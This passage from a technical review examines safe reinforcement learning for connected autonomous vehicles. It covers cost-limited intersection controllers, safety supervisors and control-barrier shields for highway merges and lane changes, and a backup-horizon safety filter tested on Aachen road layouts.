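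The method also needs no explicit model of how vehicles move, because it only has to observe the cost of what happened in the simulator. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that filters and backup policies can give strong, sometimes provable, guarantees, but point out that these often need prior knowledge of the environment or many situation-specific rules. Such knowledge is hard to obtain for a mixture of trucks, bicycles and hesitant drivers. However, the simulator contains its own vehicle model, so the policy still depends on one, even if nobody has to write it down as a safety rule.

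A third advantage is speed, because the limits affect only training and the trained controller only has to run its network. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization for Conflict-Free Management of Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that a learned intersection controller computed its commands 65 times as fast as MPC and 732 times as fast as mixed integer programming, another optimisation method. If MPC took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres before its command was ready, compared with about 20 centimetres under the learned controller.

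These are good reasons to use a cost limit in training, but not to rely on it alone to prevent collisions. Engineers can combine it with a check on every action, like the filter in the Aachen case. The Chinese paper *基于行为规约近端策略优化的自主交叉口管理方法* (2025) describes an intersection controller with formal safety checks built into its training. It reports that there were no collisions but traffic efficiency fell by 8.06%.

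### When the controller or its link fails

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a central roadside controller with cars that each made their own decisions using Autoware, an open-source driving system. In simulations of three Japanese intersections, the independent cars often yielded to one another repeatedly near the crossing point. The roadside controller avoided this and had shorter travel times and fewer conflicts.

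The drawback is that the roadside computer is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is out of service for almost nine hours a year, during which no car at the intersection receives commands.

*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* points out that a slow computer can also create a risk of collision, because cars keep moving while it calculates. By the time it has finished, a car may be too close to the crossing point to keep to its schedule.

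Losing the link to one car can be as serious as losing the computer. Suppose two cars are 30 metres from the point where their paths cross, both travelling at 10 m/s. The controller lets the first continue and orders the second to slow to 6 m/s, so that they arrive about two seconds apart. If the order is lost and the second car stays at 10 m/s, both arrive after three seconds. The first car needs 10 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so the controller can still stop it in time, but only if it detects the problem within two seconds.

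If the computer itself fails, each car needs its own rule, and a sensible one is to stop before the crossing area if there is room and otherwise continue as planned. A car too close to stop must therefore know the plan, which a single target speed doesn't provide. Zhao, Fan and colleagues define their controller's output as commands for several time steps ahead. If the cars stored these commands, ten steps would cover a one-second outage, but stopping from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² takes two seconds.

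In the system of Yu, Wang and colleagues, cars drive themselves until they enter the roadside unit's area, follow its commands there, and drive themselves again after leaving. The same onboard software could serve as part of a fallback in an outage, though the cars would probably drive hesitantly, like the Autoware cars. A sudden handover in the middle of the intersection is harder than a planned one at the edge, because the onboard sensors may not have detected a car hidden behind a building.

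In a trial on a Tokyo campus, the roadside unit took about 42 milliseconds to produce a decision. A car at 30 km/h travels 35 centimetres in that time, so ordinary delay should be manageable. The simulations used a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, but real delays vary and messages can be lost. A cost limit accounts for these failures only if they occur as often in training as they do on the road.

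### Human drivers at the same intersection

A central controller can't command a car with a human driver, so Chen, Zhu and Su (2025), in *Coordination for Complex Road Conditions at Unsignalized Intersections*, treat human-driven cars as something the automated cars can detect but not control. They tested a very small version of the problem, with one human-driven car among two or three automated ones, and assumed that the data the automated cars share contain no errors.

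Yu, Wang and colleagues simulated a more realistic mixture of 6 connected cars, 14 cars with human drivers, and pedestrians. The roadside unit detects the human-driven cars and pedestrians with lidar, so they don't need radios. Connected cars report their intended turns, but lidar can't detect a human driver's. The controller therefore has to allow for several possible paths, which loses some of the time that central coordination saves.

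The controller has no cost limit. Its reward subtracts 50 for a collision, adds 100 when all the connected cars reach their destinations, and adds 0.5 for every metre a connected car advances. The collision penalty equals the reward for one connected car advancing 100 metres. The policy has further reason to avoid crashes, because a collision can forfeit the completion bonus and the reward also penalises short times to collision. In the campus trial, the automated car stopped 8.5 metres from pedestrians.

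A controller can also influence human drivers through the cars in front of them. *Connected autonomous vehicles for improving mixed traffic efficiency in unsignalized intersections* (Peng, Keskin and colleagues, 2021) simulated two lines of human-driven cars that repeatedly crossed the same intersection, each behind an automated car. One PPO policy set the accelerations of both leaders. It learned to hold the first at a steady speed and adjust the speed of the second, so that the two lines took turns. Far fewer cars had to stop than with one automated leader or none. This works because the followers can't overtake, but a driver who arrives alone from a side road has no automated leader to follow.

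*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a network of 14 intersections, some with signals and the rest controlled by learned vehicles driving among human drivers. Collision rates generally fell when learned vehicles controlled more of the intersections, and also when total traffic fell from 7,897 vehicles to 5,911. But the simulated human drivers follow fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with drivers who misjudge a gap or wave another car through.

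## Highway merges and lane changes with a supervisor that replaces unsafe actions

A shield, unlike a cost limit, checks each action just before the car carries it out. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) presents a shield, called a safety supervisor, for an on-ramp where automated cars have to merge among human drivers before their lane ends.

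The simulated road has one through lane and a merge lane 100 metres long, and cars start at 25 to 27 m/s. Every 0.2 seconds, each automated car's policy picks one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its input covers the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres. Each car's reward is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, so a car on the highway can gain by letting another in. In one simulated merge, a highway car slowed down, a car from the ramp moved in ahead of it, and the highway car sped up again.

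An action mask removes impossible choices, such as a move into a lane that does not exist. Preventing collisions is the supervisor's job.

### Checking one car at a time

Six automated cars with five actions each have 15,625 possible combinations of actions, too many to check every 0.2 seconds. The supervisor instead takes the cars in order of urgency and checks at most five actions for each, or 30 in all. It ranks them by

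priority = merge-lane bonus + share of the merge lane used − ln(gap / (1.2 × speed))

The bonus is 0.5 on the merge lane. On the highway, the first two terms are zero. The last term is positive when a car is less than 1.2 seconds behind the one ahead. (A tiny random number breaks ties.)

For example, a car 80 metres along the merge lane at 25 m/s, with 30 metres to the car ahead, has a priority of 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A highway car at the same speed with a gap of 15 metres scores 0.69, so the merging car goes first. The highway car would have to be within about 8 metres of the car ahead of it to outrank the merging car.

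The supervisor starts with the most urgent car and predicts the paths of that car and its neighbours over the next eight steps, or 1.6 seconds. It predicts human drivers' behaviour with the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the Interstate 24 simulations, and MOBIL, a rule under which drivers change lanes when doing so is safe and lets them accelerate more. It assumes that automated cars lower in the ranking will repeat their last action.

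If the paths come too close, the supervisor replaces the chosen action with the one that keeps the largest minimum gap over the 1.6 seconds. Suppose the merging car's chosen action is to move left, and its path would overlap a human driver's after 0.8 seconds. If carrying on leaves 4 metres at the closest point and slowing down leaves 9, the car slows down. The supervisor then checks the next car in the ranking against this slower path.

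Chen and colleagues suggest running the supervisor on a roadside computer, which would receive each car's intended action by radio and return an approved one. A full check took 28 of the available 200 milliseconds in the heaviest traffic. Like a central intersection controller, this computer would be a single point of failure.

### Collision rates and speeds

The table compares a policy trained and tested with the eight-step supervisor and one trained and tested without it.

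| Cars at the start | Collision rate without supervisor | Collision rate with supervisor | Speed without | Speed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 automated, 1–3 human-driven | 0% | 0% | 23.5 m/s | 27.7 m/s |
| 2–4 automated, 2–4 human-driven | 7% | 0% | 20.3 m/s | 24.1 m/s |
| 4–6 automated, 3–5 human-driven | 16% | 0% | 21.7 m/s | 22.7 m/s |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 25.7 m/s instead of 27.7.)

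The supervisor probably makes traffic faster by giving the policy more driving practice, since each crash it prevents would have ended a training run. The table therefore combines two benefits, better training and the replacement of unsafe actions during testing. To separate them, the team would have had to test the policy trained with the supervisor after switching the supervisor off, and it reports no such test.

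Each collision rate comes from 90 runs, 30 for each of three random seeds. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, no collisions in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would still be far too high on a real ramp. But the drop from 16% in the heaviest traffic is too large to be luck.

The results for different prediction horizons are less certain. In the heaviest traffic, the collision rate was 14% with a horizon of 0.6 seconds and 3% with 1.2 seconds. It fell to zero at 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, then rose to 5% at 2.4 and 2.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues explain that a short horizon can let a car enter a position it can't escape, while a long one accumulates errors in predicting human drivers. Both explanations are plausible, but some of these differences rest on only a few collisions, since 3% of 90 runs is about three.

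A less prominent result suggests that the supervisor did not prevent collisions by itself. When the team cut the reward's collision penalty from 200 to 10 in medium traffic, 10% of runs ended in a collision. The supervisor appears to have been active in this test, because the figures for a penalty of 200 match those for the supervised system, not the unsupervised one. If so, the zeros in the table depended partly on a policy that had already learned to avoid dangerous situations.

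### Limiting how fast a gap may close

Another kind of shield replaces the forecast of the next second or two with a condition on the next step alone. It starts from a safety margin, for instance the gap to the car ahead minus the smallest gap allowed. The condition is

next margin ≥ (1 − λ) × present margin

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 (and has nothing to do with the multiplier λ in the previous section). A margin for which the controller can always meet such a condition is called a control barrier function (CBF).

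With a margin of 10 metres, a λ of 0.2 and a half-second step, the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres in one step, which is a closing speed of 4 m/s. If it shrinks by the full 2 metres, the margin is 8 metres at the next step and may shrink by only 1.6 metres, or 3.2 m/s. The car has to approach more slowly as it gets closer, and the margin never falls below zero as long as every step meets the condition.

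The right λ depends on the length of the step. With a λ of 0.2, a controller that acts a hundred times a second could close a 10-metre margin at 200 m/s, which is no restriction, so it needs a much smaller value. The condition also covers only the next step, so a car can meet it at each step until it reaches one where its brakes are too weak to do so. The next section discusses this problem.

### Testing lane changes before making them

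Han, Zhou and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning*, use this condition to test a policy's lane choices. The policy picks "keep lane", "change left" or "change right", and a separate controller turns the choice into steering and acceleration. They divided the work this way because the cars zigzagged when the policy set steering and acceleration directly.

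Before the car acts, the controller searches for steering and acceleration that meet the barrier condition and stay as close as possible to the planned manoeuvre. To keep its lane, the car needs a distance of at least 18.5 metres to the car ahead. To change lanes, it also needs that distance to the cars in front and behind in the new lane. If the search finds no solution, the controller tries the remaining lane choice with the highest estimated value. If none works, the car makes an emergency stop.

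The team tested this on a three-lane freeway in the CARLA simulator, with simulated human drivers and automated cars that shared their positions, speeds, intended actions and detected objects. In the run shown in the paper, the smallest gap was 18.5 metres, exactly the limit. The comparison policy, which had no shield, collided. Sharing detected objects also let a car leave a blocked lane before it could see the obstruction round the corner.

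The shielded policy's best total reward was about 1,940 and the unshielded policy's was about 7, but a shielded episode lasted about 30 minutes, while an unshielded one ended in a crash after about 5 seconds. Because the durations differ by a larger factor than the rewards, the reward gap reflects how long the cars survived rather than how well they drove.

The paper also reports no unsafe actions with the shield and 242,976 without it in the densest traffic. The zero is almost true by definition, since the shield executes a lane choice only if it passes the test. *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020), which describes an earlier version of the system, gives 242,976 as the number of actions that the shield changed. It is hard to see how the figure could be both, and an unshielded run that ends within seconds leaves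 little time for so many unsafe actions.

The proof also has a gap. The formula lets the car miss the barrier condition by a small amount, at a large penalty, so that the search does not fail too easily. The guarantee therefore depends on how tightly these violations are limited. If the car misses by up to Z at every step, the margin can fall to −Z/λ. With Z at 0.5 metres and λ at 0.2, the margin can fall to 2.5 metres below zero, which still leaves 16 of the 18.5 metres. With λ at 0.02, it can fall to 25 metres below zero, more than the entire safe distance.

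### A limit on headway

A fixed distance suits only one speed. A gap of 18.5 metres is a headway of 0.74 seconds at 25 m/s but 3.7 seconds at 5 m/s, which wastes a lot of road. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, by Hegde and Bouroche at Trinity College Dublin, therefore bases its shield on time. The shield requires a headway of at least 0.5 seconds, or 12.5 metres at 25 m/s, plus a small buffer because the required distance grows whenever the car speeds up.

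The shield is called hybrid because it treats the two directions of movement differently. Along the lane, a solver makes the smallest correction to the car's speed that satisfies the barrier condition. For lane changes, the shield follows rules. A car may start a lane change only if the gaps to the cars in front and behind in the new lane meet the condition, with the gap behind calculated from the rear car's speed. If the gaps stop meeting the condition partway through, the car steers back. Each car runs its own shield, without a roadside computer.

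The shield checks the commands 15 times a second with a λ of 0.0325. For a 10-metre margin, this allows a closing speed of about 4.9 m/s, which is close to the 4 m/s in the example above even though λ is very different.

Hegde and Bouroche trained their policy at a merge like that of Chen and colleagues and ran 100 test episodes at each traffic level:

| Traffic | Crashes with shield | Crashes without | Speed with shield | Speed without |
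|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (2–6 cars) | 0 | 6.3 | 28.4 m/s | 27.7 m/s |
| Moderate (4–8 cars) | 0 | 5.0 | 26.5 m/s | 27.3 m/s |

The shield hardly changed speeds. With it, headway stayed at or above half a second in the test runs during training, while the unshielded policy often broke that limit. Headway is better evidence than the crash count because it measures how close the cars came even when they didn't crash.

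But the test conditions favoured the shield. Every car was connected, every message arrived without delay, and the cars started 50 metres apart. The team left out traffic with more than eight cars because it might offer too few chances for a safe lane change, but such traffic would test a shield hardest. The unshielded comparison used the policy design of Chen and colleagues without their supervisor, so these results don't show which of the two shields is better.

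### Drivers who do not behave as predicted

All three systems depend on assumptions about what other drivers will do. Prediction was easy for Chen and colleagues' supervisor because it used the same formulas that controlled the simulated human drivers, apart from 5% random noise. Real drivers are harder to predict because they may look at their phones or close a gap to keep someone out.

If the supervisor predicts that a human driver will hold 25 m/s but the driver brakes at 4 m/s², after 1.6 seconds the car is 5 metres behind its predicted position and 6.4 m/s slower. The supervisor makes a new prediction every 0.2 seconds, so it soon detects the braking, but by then an automated car may be halfway into the lane behind the braking car. Smaller errors can matter too. When the team tested model predictive control with the same driver formulas, cars collided in 40% of runs in the heaviest traffic.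 The team attributes this to the noise and to small differences between the controller's model and the simulator.

MOBIL, the lane-change model for the simulated human drivers, does not account for the end of the merge lane, so some drivers were held up on the ramp unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues plan to use better driver models.

Han and colleagues simulate human drivers, but their proof covers the automated car's movement plus a disturbance of limited size. Hard braking by the car ahead also shrinks the gap, and the proof allows for it only if that limit is large enough. Their guarantee for a group of cars requires every member to follow the same safety rule, which human drivers do not. Han and Miao also assume that all shared messages are true, so a false position would be used in the barrier condition as if it were correct.

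A half-second headway depends just as heavily on cooperation. At 25 m/s, it leaves a gap of 12.5 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind can brake at only 6 m/s², the rear car needs 13 metres more to stop, so it hits the front car even if both start braking at the same instant. Hegde and Bouroche leave mixed traffic for future work.

In *Joint longitudinal-lateral trajectory planning for CAVs in mixed traffic at signalized intersections* (Liu, 2026), a supervisor simulates how human drivers will react where cars have to change lanes before a traffic light, then chooses between the learned policy and a rule-based one. This method did better than conventional and learned alternatives in experiments with traffic data from Langfang, China. Keeping a rule-based policy in reserve is sensible, but the supervisor may choose the wrong policy if its model of human drivers is wrong.

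The platoon-joining shield from Yin and colleagues, described in an earlier section, uses no forecast. It requires a time to collision of at least two seconds for a lane change and one second for a speed change, both calculated from current speeds. Errors in a driver model therefore cannot affect it, but it also cannot predict braking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) criticises learned planners for treating nearby drivers' predicted intentions as facts, and proposes a planner that accounts for the uncertainty in those predictions.

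The most cautious option is to plan for the worst the other driver could do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested shields in CARLA that allow for any braking or acceleration by a car outside their control, while information about that car arrives late. These shields don't need to predict the driver, but they intervene earlier and for longer as the delay grows, even when the driver does nothing dangerous. On a busy ramp, a car with such a shield might wait a very long time for a gap.

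### When no action passes, and when the replacement is abrupt

Chen and colleagues' supervisor picks the action with the largest predicted gap, even if that gap is unsafe, so a replacement action can still lead to a collision. If all five actions would, the car takes the least bad one, which is reasonable in an emergency.

Han and colleagues use the emergency stop instead. Xu and colleagues object that the stop has no safety guarantee of its own, which is a serious problem on a freeway. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops after 56 metres. A human driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed, who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 105 metres to stop but has only 86. The shield's emergency stop would therefore cause a rear-end collision while preventing the one ahead. Han and colleagues give the policy a large penalty for reaching a state where it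 has to stop, so it should learn to avoid such states, but the penalty does not guarantee that it will.

Switching to a replacement action can be abrupt even when the replacement is safe. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most safety filters either leave an action unchanged or replace it entirely, and researchers have paid little attention to how a filter should intervene, as opposed to when.

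A car can also switch back and forth between the policy's action and the shield's. Suppose the policy selects "speed up" towards a short gap and the shield slows the car instead. The gap grows, the next "speed up" passes the check, the gap shrinks, and the shield overrides the policy again. *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing* (2025) names this "switching instability" as a common fault of systems that override a learned policy. The delayed-information shields in *Towards Responsible AI* also turned on and off within a single run, particularly with longer delays. Each switch is safe for the car that makes it, but repeated braking in dense traffic can start a stop-and-go wave.

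Hegde and Bouroche's shield avoids some abrupt changes by making the smallest correction needed to the car's speed. Its lane-change rule is still abrupt, since a car halfway across may have to turn back. The shield checks the car ahead and two cars in the new lane, but not the car behind in the old lane, which may already have started to close the gap. In the simulation, that car also has a shield and can make room, but a human driver might not.

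### What a policy learns behind a shield

Shields can help training, as the faster learning at the on-ramp suggests, but they also prevent the policy from being trained on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose a policy values "change left" at 8 and "keep lane" at 6, but changing left would cause a crash. The shield blocks the lane change, and the car keeps its lane. The training software then has to record either "change left" or "keep lane" with the reward.

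Recording "change left" moves the estimate for a dangerous action towards the result of a safe one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises basing value estimates on the action the car carried out, which is the one that Chen and colleagues and Han and Miao record. The estimate for "keep lane" is then accurate. But because the car never makes the change, it never has the crash, so the estimate for "change left" stays at 8 and the policy may keep proposing it forever.

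Han and Miao's counts suggest that something like this happened. Over the last ten episodes of training, their shield still changed an average of 4,416 actions per episode in the lightest traffic and 242,976 in the densest. If every vehicle ran the policy for the full 2,000 steps, those are about 2% and 13% of all decisions. Some of the changed actions may have been random ones that the algorithm tried deliberately. Han and Miao reasonably present the counts as collisions avoided, but the counts also show how much the cars still relied on the shield.

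*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable safety filter can perform as well as any policy that obeys the same safety limits. This contradicts a common belief among engineers that strict filtering during training must limit how good the final policy can be. However, the result concerns what training can achieve in principle, and the filter remains part of the system.

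That last condition is important on the road. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a shield that enforces safety in training does not make the policy safe on its own, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards. It also warns that a filter that intervenes constantly can take the vehicle far from the behaviour its designers intended. If the shield's computer fails or its messages stop, the car is left with a policy that was never trained on the results of its worst choices.

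One remedy is to penalize interventions during training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the size of the correction from the reward, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains the policy directly to match the corrected action.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using the shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the policy learns to meet a cost limit without it. The survey also notes that a badly designed shield can make a policy too cautious by keeping it from ever encountering some situations. Lifting the shield would expose the policy to those situations, including crashes, which are acceptable in a simulator.

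## A roundabout and an intersection in Aachen with a filter that corrects each action

One-step barrier conditions, like those in the lane-change shields, can require braking too late. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published a safety filter that avoids this by looking ahead to the point where every vehicle has stopped. They tested it in simulation on the layouts of a roundabout in Neuweiler and an intersection without signals on Neuköllner Straße, both in Aachen, Germany.

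The simulations put 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection, with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Every 0.1 seconds, a learned policy gives each car a target speed and steering angle, which software converts into an acceleration and a steering rate. If these are unsafe, the filter moves them to the nearest safe pair, which makes it a form of action projection. "Nearest" means the pair with the smallest value of

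0.1 × (change in acceleration)² + (change in steering rate)²

with acceleration in m/s² and steering rate in radians per second. Suppose the car could avoid a collision either by braking 2 m/s² harder or by changing its steering rate by 0.5. Braking costs 0.4 and steering 0.25, so of these two the filter would choose steering. It can also combine a little of each.

### When a one-step condition demands braking too late

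The one-step condition allows the safety margin to shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. A car approaching a stopped one at 50 km/h covers 1.39 metres per step, so with λ at 0.5 it can hold its speed until the margin falls below 2.8 metres. But the car needs 16 metres to stop at 6 m/s², the hardest braking in these tests, so the condition first requires braking about 13 metres too late.

At that point, no acceleration within the car's limits satisfies the condition, so the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. A filter has recursive feasibility if having a safe action now ensures that it will have one at every later step. The barrier shield of Han and colleagues lacks this property.

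A smaller λ would help in this example. At 0.04, the condition starts to slow the car 35 metres away and never requires braking harder than about 5.6 m/s². But 35 metres is more than twice the stopping distance, so the car would lose time at every queue. The same λ would also fail at higher speeds. At 80 km/h, it could require braking at 8.9 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply.

### Looking ahead to a standstill

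The new filter checks an action by predicting what would happen if the cars took their chosen actions for one step, then braked as hard as possible while steering along the centre of their lanes until all had stopped. From 50 km/h, this takes at most 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. At each predicted step, the filter measures the gaps between cars and from each car to the edges of its lane. It uses the cars' true rectangular outlines and subtracts a required clearance of 10 cm between cars and 2 cm at the lane edge.

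The smallest margin in a prediction where everyone brakes immediately is the backup value, B. Each pair of cars and each lane edge has its own B, and the filter requires

B at the next step ≥ (1 − λ) × B now.

If the stopped car is 30 metres away, B is about 14 metres, because the approaching car needs 16 metres to stop. Holding 50 km/h reduces B by 1.39 metres per step. With λ at 0.5, the filter requires braking once B falls below 2.8 metres, when the stopped car is about 19 metres away and the approaching car still has enough room to stop.

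The safety proof assumes that, at the start, every car could stop safely if all of them braked fully, so no B is negative. If they do brake, they follow the predicted paths and the smallest margin ahead cannot decrease, so full braking always satisfies the condition. Any other action that satisfies it also keeps B at zero or above, so every car could still stop safely at the next step, where the same argument applies.

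Full braking by every vehicle satisfies the conditions for all neighbours and lane edges at once, so the conditions cannot conflict with each other, unlike the cost limits of Lian and colleagues, which did. The prediction includes the braking of the car behind.

Earlier backup filters predicted the system's motion over a fixed time and required it to end in a set of states already known to be safe. According to *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), engineers can often build such a set around an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain. For cars, a safe standstill already provides such a set, so engineers do not have to build one.

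The exact conditions are hard to optimise, so the filter solves a simplified problem and checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails, the filter corrects the simplified problem and tries again, up to three times, before switching to full braking. An inaccurate solver can therefore cause unnecessary braking, but it cannot let an unsafe action through.

### Sharing the permitted decrease

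The gap between two cars depends on what both do next, but each car runs its own filter without information about the other's next action. Without a rule for dividing the spare distance, each car could use all of it.

Once per step, each car broadcasts its state and route. Two neighbours can then compute the same pair of braking predictions and the same spare distance, and divide it by a fixed formula:

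rear car's share = (distance to the front car + 4.6) / (distance to the front car + 9.2)

This is the version for one car following another. The distance is measured in metres between the cars' reference points, and 4.6 is the length of a car. When the cars are 20 metres apart, the rear car gets 84% of the usable margin and the front car gets 16%. Suppose the braking predictions leave a margin of 3 metres where the cars come closest. With λ at 0.5, the cars may use 1.5 metres of it, 1.26 for the rear car and 0.24 for the front car. If both use their full shares, 1.5 metres remain.

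Both cars measure these distances along the same line, fixed in advance from the braking predictions. An older method gives each car half of the permitted decrease and has it check its path against the other's braking prediction. Over a step of finite length, both cars can turn at once, and their combined decrease may then exceed the permitted total.

Because the shares are fixed, the cars do not have to negotiate, but the filter also rejects some safe combinations in which one car would use more than its share and the other less.

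### Comparison with other filters

The group's earlier filter, in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), dealt only with collisions with road boundaries, and it prevented all of those that an undertrained policy would have caused. For the Aachen comparison, the researchers again chose undertrained policies, ten in total, which drove fast and crashed often. They tested each policy on the map where it had trained and on the other one, for a total of 60 runs of one simulated minute each.

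| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs where full braking ceased to be safe | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Four one-step filters from earlier research | 0.25–1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – | 0.75–1.12 |
| One-step condition with exact outlines | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
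| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New filter on a central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| New filter in each car | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter's problem had no solution. Such steps made up 18% to 59% of all steps. The cause was the short horizon rather than crude vehicle shapes. The one-step filter with exact outlines still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, while a version of the new filter with rounded outlines had none. However, rounding the outlines doubled the number of switches to full braking.

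Model predictive shielding checks whether the cars could still stop safely after an action, and replaces the action with full braking if they could not. It was just as safe as the new filter but switched to full braking 20 times as often. At ten steps a second, each car switched about once every 1.5 seconds with shielding and once every 30 seconds with the new filter. Almost as many cars reached their exits with shielding, so the advantage of projection here is probably a smoother ride rather than more capacity.

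The fixed-horizon filter had the same 3.3 switches as the new filter but lost its guarantee in 14 runs. A version of the new filter with the older half-and-half split lost its guarantee in four runs. Neither had any collisions, so crash counts alone would not have distinguished them from the new filter.

The lack of collisions on an unfamiliar map is expected from the proof, because the guarantee does not depend on the policy's training. But the simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filter uses to predict their motion. The result therefore confirms that the software carries out the method correctly, but gives little evidence about how the method would work with real cars.

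Running the filter in each car also avoids the single point of failure of a central intersection computer. With 50 vehicles, each car's filter took an average of 8 milliseconds per step, while the central version exceeded the available 100 milliseconds with 20 or more vehicles. Dividing the work among the cars reduced their average speed by at most 5%.

### Rewards based on the barrier condition

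A barrier condition can also help train a policy. Instead of correcting an unsafe action, the training software measures how far the action misses the condition and subtracts a penalty from the reward. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, proposed such a reward in May, using a one-step condition:

penalty = amount by which the action misses the condition / threshold, up to a maximum of 1

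With a threshold of 0.2, an action that misses the condition by 0.05 receives a penalty of 0.25, and one that meets it receives none. The policy therefore gets a signal before any crash occurs. The full safety term averages the penalties for other vehicles and for the left and right road edges.

They compared this reward with two common alternatives, which penalise short distances or a short time to collision. In a simulated multi-lane intersection at the scale of model cars, each policy gained one point for every car that reached its exit, lost one for every collision, and lost a small amount for uncomfortable driving. The table gives the scores for one minute.

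| Safety reward | Settings tried | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Time to collision | 20 | −2.3 | 7.7 |
| Distance | 24 | −2.8 | 4.5 |

The averages depend partly on which settings the researchers chose to test. At its best setting, the time-to-collision reward scored only 0.8 below the barrier reward, a difference of less than one car per minute. The barrier reward's main benefit is that it needs less tuning, because it has one safety setting instead of two and worked well across the tested range.

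Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a barrier filter would have corrected each policy, without applying the corrections. The calculated correction was 1.3% for the best barrier-trained policy, compared with 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The barrier reward therefore reduced the need for a filter but did not eliminate it.

In November, Xu and colleagues replaced the one-step condition in the reward with the new backup condition. This penalises an action as soon as the cars could no longer stop safely after it, even if the collision is still two seconds away. They trained ten policies with each reward and tested them without a filter:

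| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The one-step reward did little better than time to collision on the training map and worse on the unseen one, so the large drop in collisions came from the longer horizon. Policies trained with the longer horizon drove at about 20 km/h during training, compared with about 24 km/h for the others, but slower driving probably explains at most a small part of the drop. On the unseen map, even these policies collided about once every 1.7 kilometres, so a better reward does not remove the need for a filter on a new road.

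### Practising with the filter switched on

A policy has to practise on a new road to adapt to it, and without a filter it crashes while practising. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the ten unsafe policies for 100 more rounds on each map with the filter switched on, and no collisions occurred. Without a filter, the same policies averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre during training with the time-to-collision reward and 0.96 with the backup-horizon reward.

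The training software records the action the policy proposed, even if the filter changed it, and treats the filter as part of the environment. As with the lane-change shields, the policy could then keep proposing unsafe actions, so the reward includes a penalty for each intervention:

penalty = 0.3 × (change in acceleration / 13.9 + change in steering rate / 0.61)

The two divisors are the top speed in m/s and the largest steering angle in radians. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the filter changes it to braking at 1 m/s², the penalty is about 0.09.

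When the policies drove without the filter after training, their collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, with most of the drop in the first 40 rounds. The same policies had collided 1.39 times per kilometre in the filter comparison, and the paper does not explain why the starting figure here is lower. Training with the time-to-collision reward but no filter lowered the rate only to 0.59. The number of cars reaching their exits rose by about a fifth, so the policies did not become safer by standing still.

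Training with model predictive shielding also reduced the rate to 0.04. Training with a reliable filter and a penalty for interventions therefore seems to matter more than whether the filter projects actions or replaces them.

A rate of 0.04 is still one collision every 25 kilometres, so the filter has to stay on after training. It changed fewer of the trained policies' actions, though (6.1%, down from 13.7%), and switched to full braking 0.23 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps, down from 3.1.

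### Against recorded drivers

A drone had filmed traffic on the Neuweiler roundabout for a public dataset. Xu and colleagues selected the periods with only cars and vans on the road, a total of 1,264 vehicles and 115 kilometres of driving. They replaced every driver with a trained policy and the filter. Each simulated vehicle had the same dimensions, entry time, entry speed and route as the recorded one.

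| | Recorded drivers | Policies with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles stopping before the ring | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Typical jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

Travel time fell by 14%, and no simulated vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary. However, jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was almost four times as high. Passengers would probably notice the increased jerk, which neither the reward nor the filter discouraged.

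The policies saved about 90% of the time before the merge point. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.89 seconds away, and the policies had the same chance at 1.39 seconds. If the circulating car is travelling at 8 m/s, those times equal gaps of 31 and 11 metres.

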